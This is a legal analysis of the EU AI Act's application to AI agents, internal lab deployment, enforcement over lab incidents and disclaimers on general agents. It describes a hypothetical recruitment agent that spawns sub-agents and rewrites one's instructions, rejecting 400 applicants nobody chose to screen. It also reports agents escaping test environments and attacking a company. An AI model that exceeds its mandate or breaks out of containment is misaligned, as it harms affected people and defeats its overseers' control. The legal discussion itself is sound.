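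In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) examines the related problem of when two AI systems count as the same one. In one example, a vendor offers two face-recognition systems to two airports. Both use the same open-source models and pass the same tests, but one is faster and costs much more. Officials treat them as the same product, but the vendor disagrees. Ferrario argues that the AI Act contains no test of its own for such disputes over stand-alone systems. He proposes comparing what each system is for and which standards it must meet, such as those for accuracy and fairness.

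He does not discuss workflows, but a test based on function would favour the applicant, since the office built the program to decide on allowances. However, the test would not show that the program is AI. If the model only translated the refusal letter after the rules had produced the result, the program would have the same function, but the model would have played no part in the decision.

It is more useful to ask how much of the decision depends on the model's output. If the model misreads a payslip, the applicant can correct the error by sending a clearer photograph, so there is a reasonable case for treating the model as separate from the rest of the program. If the model instead judged whether her explanation for a gap in her income was credible, it would settle the hardest part of the decision. The office should then have to treat the whole program as the AI system, even though its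 workflow diagram would look the same.

### Agents that make agents

A recruitment firm tells an AI agent to fill twelve warehouse jobs. Overnight the agent creates a second agent to schedule interviews and a third to read and score the applications. When the shortlist comes out too long, the first agent rewrites the third one's instructions. By morning the third agent has rejected 400 people, although nobody at the firm decided to use a screening tool.

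Each of the three agents clearly meets the definition in Article 3(1). They could also form one system, since they share a goal and an operator. Recital 12 supports this view, because it describes adaptiveness as a capacity to learn that lets a system change while in use. *Snitem* supports treating them as separate systems, because scoring applicants is a high-risk use and arranging interviews is not. The Commission notes that people sometimes call such combinations "agentic AI", but that the relationship between that term and "AI agent" is still evolving.

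The provider cannot be one of the agents, because Article 3(3) defines a provider as a natural or legal person, a public authority or another body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The recruitment firm fits the "has one developed" part of this definition reasonably well, and the definition does not require the firm to know what its agents were building. In the SkypeOut case, the Court likewise held Skype responsible to its customers for calls that other companies carried.

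The firm's best defence is that it bought a finished product. If the seller advertised an agent that creates its own helpers, the helpers are arguably parts of the seller's system, and the firm is only a deployer, the AI Act's term for a professional user. Article 25 makes a deployer the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Here, though, an agent made the change while following a very general instruction, so the firm would deny having asked for a screening tool, and the seller would deny having offered one.

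If a court accepted both defences, nobody would owe the 400 applicants a provider's duties. In the SCHUFA case, the Court rejected a reading that would have left a similar gap. Unless the seller had promoted the agent for recruitment, the Court would probably avoid the gap here by treating the firm as the provider, because the firm set the goal and used the result.

Changes over time cause another difficulty. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first conformity assessment and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. Ferrario treats a substantial modification as the point where a system becomes legally new. In his main example, a hospital's triage system performs badly on older patients during an outbreak. The provider therefore retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints, while the hospital's engineers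 make their own changes. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

Agents that rewrite one another could make changes every few minutes that might count as substantial, and nobody can repeat an assessment that often. Planned changes do not count as substantial, so providers have a strong incentive to describe in advance a very wide range of changes that their agents may make. The more precise and testable statements of intended purpose that Ferrario calls for would limit this.

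When the agents belong to different companies, as when a shopper's agent negotiates with a shop's agent, the case for treating them as a single system is weak. Each company would normally be responsible for its own agent, much as the Court in the Gmail case attributed the conveyance of signals to the companies that carried them.

### Inside the laboratory

A laboratory builds a coding agent on its newest model and gives it only to its own engineers, some of them in Paris, who use it to improve the next model. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) analyses this kind of use, which can last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and the evaluator METR estimated in spring 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

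Article 3(1) makes no distinction between internal and external systems, so any exemption for the laboratory would have to come from Article 2, on scope. Under Article 2(1)(a), the AI Act applies to providers who put AI systems into service in the Union. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". Giving the agent to engineers in Paris fits those words quite well. Pistillo adds that the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the Union. That could include a laboratory in California whose agent produces research results for colleagues in Paris.

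The model inside the agent is harder to bring within the Act, because Article 2(1)(a) covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97. Under one sentence of that recital, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Under another, the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The AI Office and the laboratory can therefore both quote Recital 97 in support of opposing positions.

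Pistillo cites the German beef case of 1989 to show that a recital can help interpret an article. He then applies the rule from the Swedish cattle case to Recital 109, which seems to exempt people who only *use* a model for science, whereas Article 2(6) requires the model to have been developed for science. These two positions are compatible if the meaning of "placing on the market" is open enough for Recital 97 to clarify it. Article 3(10) refers broadly to supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, but supply on a market normally involves two parties. Pistillo concedes that his widest reading would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

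If only a recital brings its model within the law, the laboratory can also ask the Court to apply the limit in that recital. That is a fair argument, but it would not help this laboratory much, because an agent that helps build the next commercial model is probably essential to a product.

The laboratory is in a stronger position than the welfare office because the research exclusions are in the articles. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models "specifically developed" and deployed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. In Recital 25 the legislator narrowed the first exclusion by adding that any other AI system used for research should remain subject to the Act. It also treated product-oriented research separately, exempting it only until the product is in service.

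The AI Act does not define "scientific" research. Pistillo draws an analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific research done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year from research aimed at products. By this analogy, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, to study whether safety training corrects it, is a scientific tool, while an agent that makes the company's chips run more efficiently during training is a product tool.

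The laboratory could answer with Recital 159 of the GDPR, which counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Pistillo also accepts that size is a poor guide to what counts as science, since the particle physics centre CERN runs experiments with thousands of researchers. But a court may not need to choose between chemicals law and data protection law, because the words "specifically" and "sole" already exclude an agent that also fixes the billing software or that the company plans to sell in spring. The gene editing judgment supports the same result, since the Court read an exemption strictly and used a recital to narrow it.

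Article 2(8) gives the laboratory more room to argue that it is excluded, because it could describe everything before the public release as development. Pistillo argues that the exclusion ends when the company deploys the system internally. That is the more natural reading of "put into service", since the definition includes own use. In practice, it is hard to establish when internal use began, because engineers often start relying on an agent while they are still testing it, and the company may have no record of when testing became use.

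### Questions from Brussels

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission first used them that month, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 9 October it convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can monitor models, and AI that improves AI. Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents on the same day, as reported in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

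Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and had sent formal requests for information. Among other things, it asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

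By early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc, who relays their account, notes that fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Nobody seems to dispute that the escaped agents were AI systems. The legal argument is about whether the AI Act covers research. Both incidents happened during tests, and Article 2(8) excludes "any" testing before a model reaches the market or enters service, so lawyers have doubted that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources disagreed, saying the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

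That view has some support in Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of such models. The Code of Practice for these models extends the assessment to development before release, but a voluntary code cannot override an exclusion in an article. Much therefore depends on whether the models that escaped had already been released. If a company was testing a model it had already released, the test did not take place before the model reached the market, so the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not apply. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would have to show that the company had already put it into service internally, or that the word "development" in Article 55 prevails over the exclusion.

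The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape does not fit the definition of such testing, even when it leads to an attack on a real company. Article 3(57) defines it as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, meant to gather data. Taken literally, the AI Act would therefore cover a planned trial outside the laboratory but not a test that went badly wrong. The Court would dislike that result and could try to avoid it by reading the exclusion strictly. Still, "any research, testing or development activity" is clear language, and recitals about safety cannot remove an exclusion that the legislator put in an article.

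### "Not intended for recruitment"

The last system is a general agent sold to the public. Its terms forbid customers to use it for evaluating job applicants, granting loans or deciding on benefits, though it does all three competently when asked. It is clearly an AI system. Under Recital 100, a system that contains a general-purpose model and can therefore serve a variety of purposes is a general-purpose AI system. Recital 97 distinguishes the model from the system. Whether a system is high-risk usually depends on its intended purpose, as shown in the provider's own documents and advertising, and neither recital makes a system high-risk because of what it can do.

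The provider has a strong textual argument. Every capable general agent can rank job applicants. If that ability were enough, all of them would be high-risk and the word "intended" would have no function. In *Diagramm Halbach*, the Court required a medical device to have both a stated medical purpose and an objective ability to serve it, so ability alone was not enough.

The argument against the provider starts from the brain recorder case, in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a disclaimer to be clear and not arbitrary. A company contradicts itself if its terms ban recruitment while its website shows the agent ranking CVs, and its sales material counts as well as its terms. A slogan such as "does anything your HR team can do" supports the argument less clearly. The comparison with the brain recorder is also weaker than it looks, because that machine could not diagnose anyone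 without extra software, whereas a customer can turn a general agent into a recruitment tool with a one-sentence instruction.

If the disclaimer holds, the responsibility moves to the customer. Suppose a baker with nine employees asks the agent to rank forty applicants. Under Article 25, she may have changed the system's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk AI system, although she could argue that a single request does not modify anything. The original provider would normally have to give her the information and technical access she needs to comply, but Article 25(2) releases it from this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The disclaimer would then relieve the company of both the responsibility for the high-risk use and the duty to help the baker, who would have to document a model she has never seen. This is close to the SCHUFA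 case, where the company that understood the score would have owed no explanation of it. The Court would have good reason to examine such disclaimers closely, even if it accepts them in principle.

A disclaimer has much less effect on the duties for the underlying model. The Commission says a model's level of autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it considers designating the model as having systemic risk. Autonomy hardly matters under Article 3(1), because almost all software has some, but in designation it can trigger the risk-assessment duties that the AI Office is now asking OpenAI and Anthropic about. Those duties take account of how the model behaves as an agent, and they apply whatever the provider writes in its terms of use.
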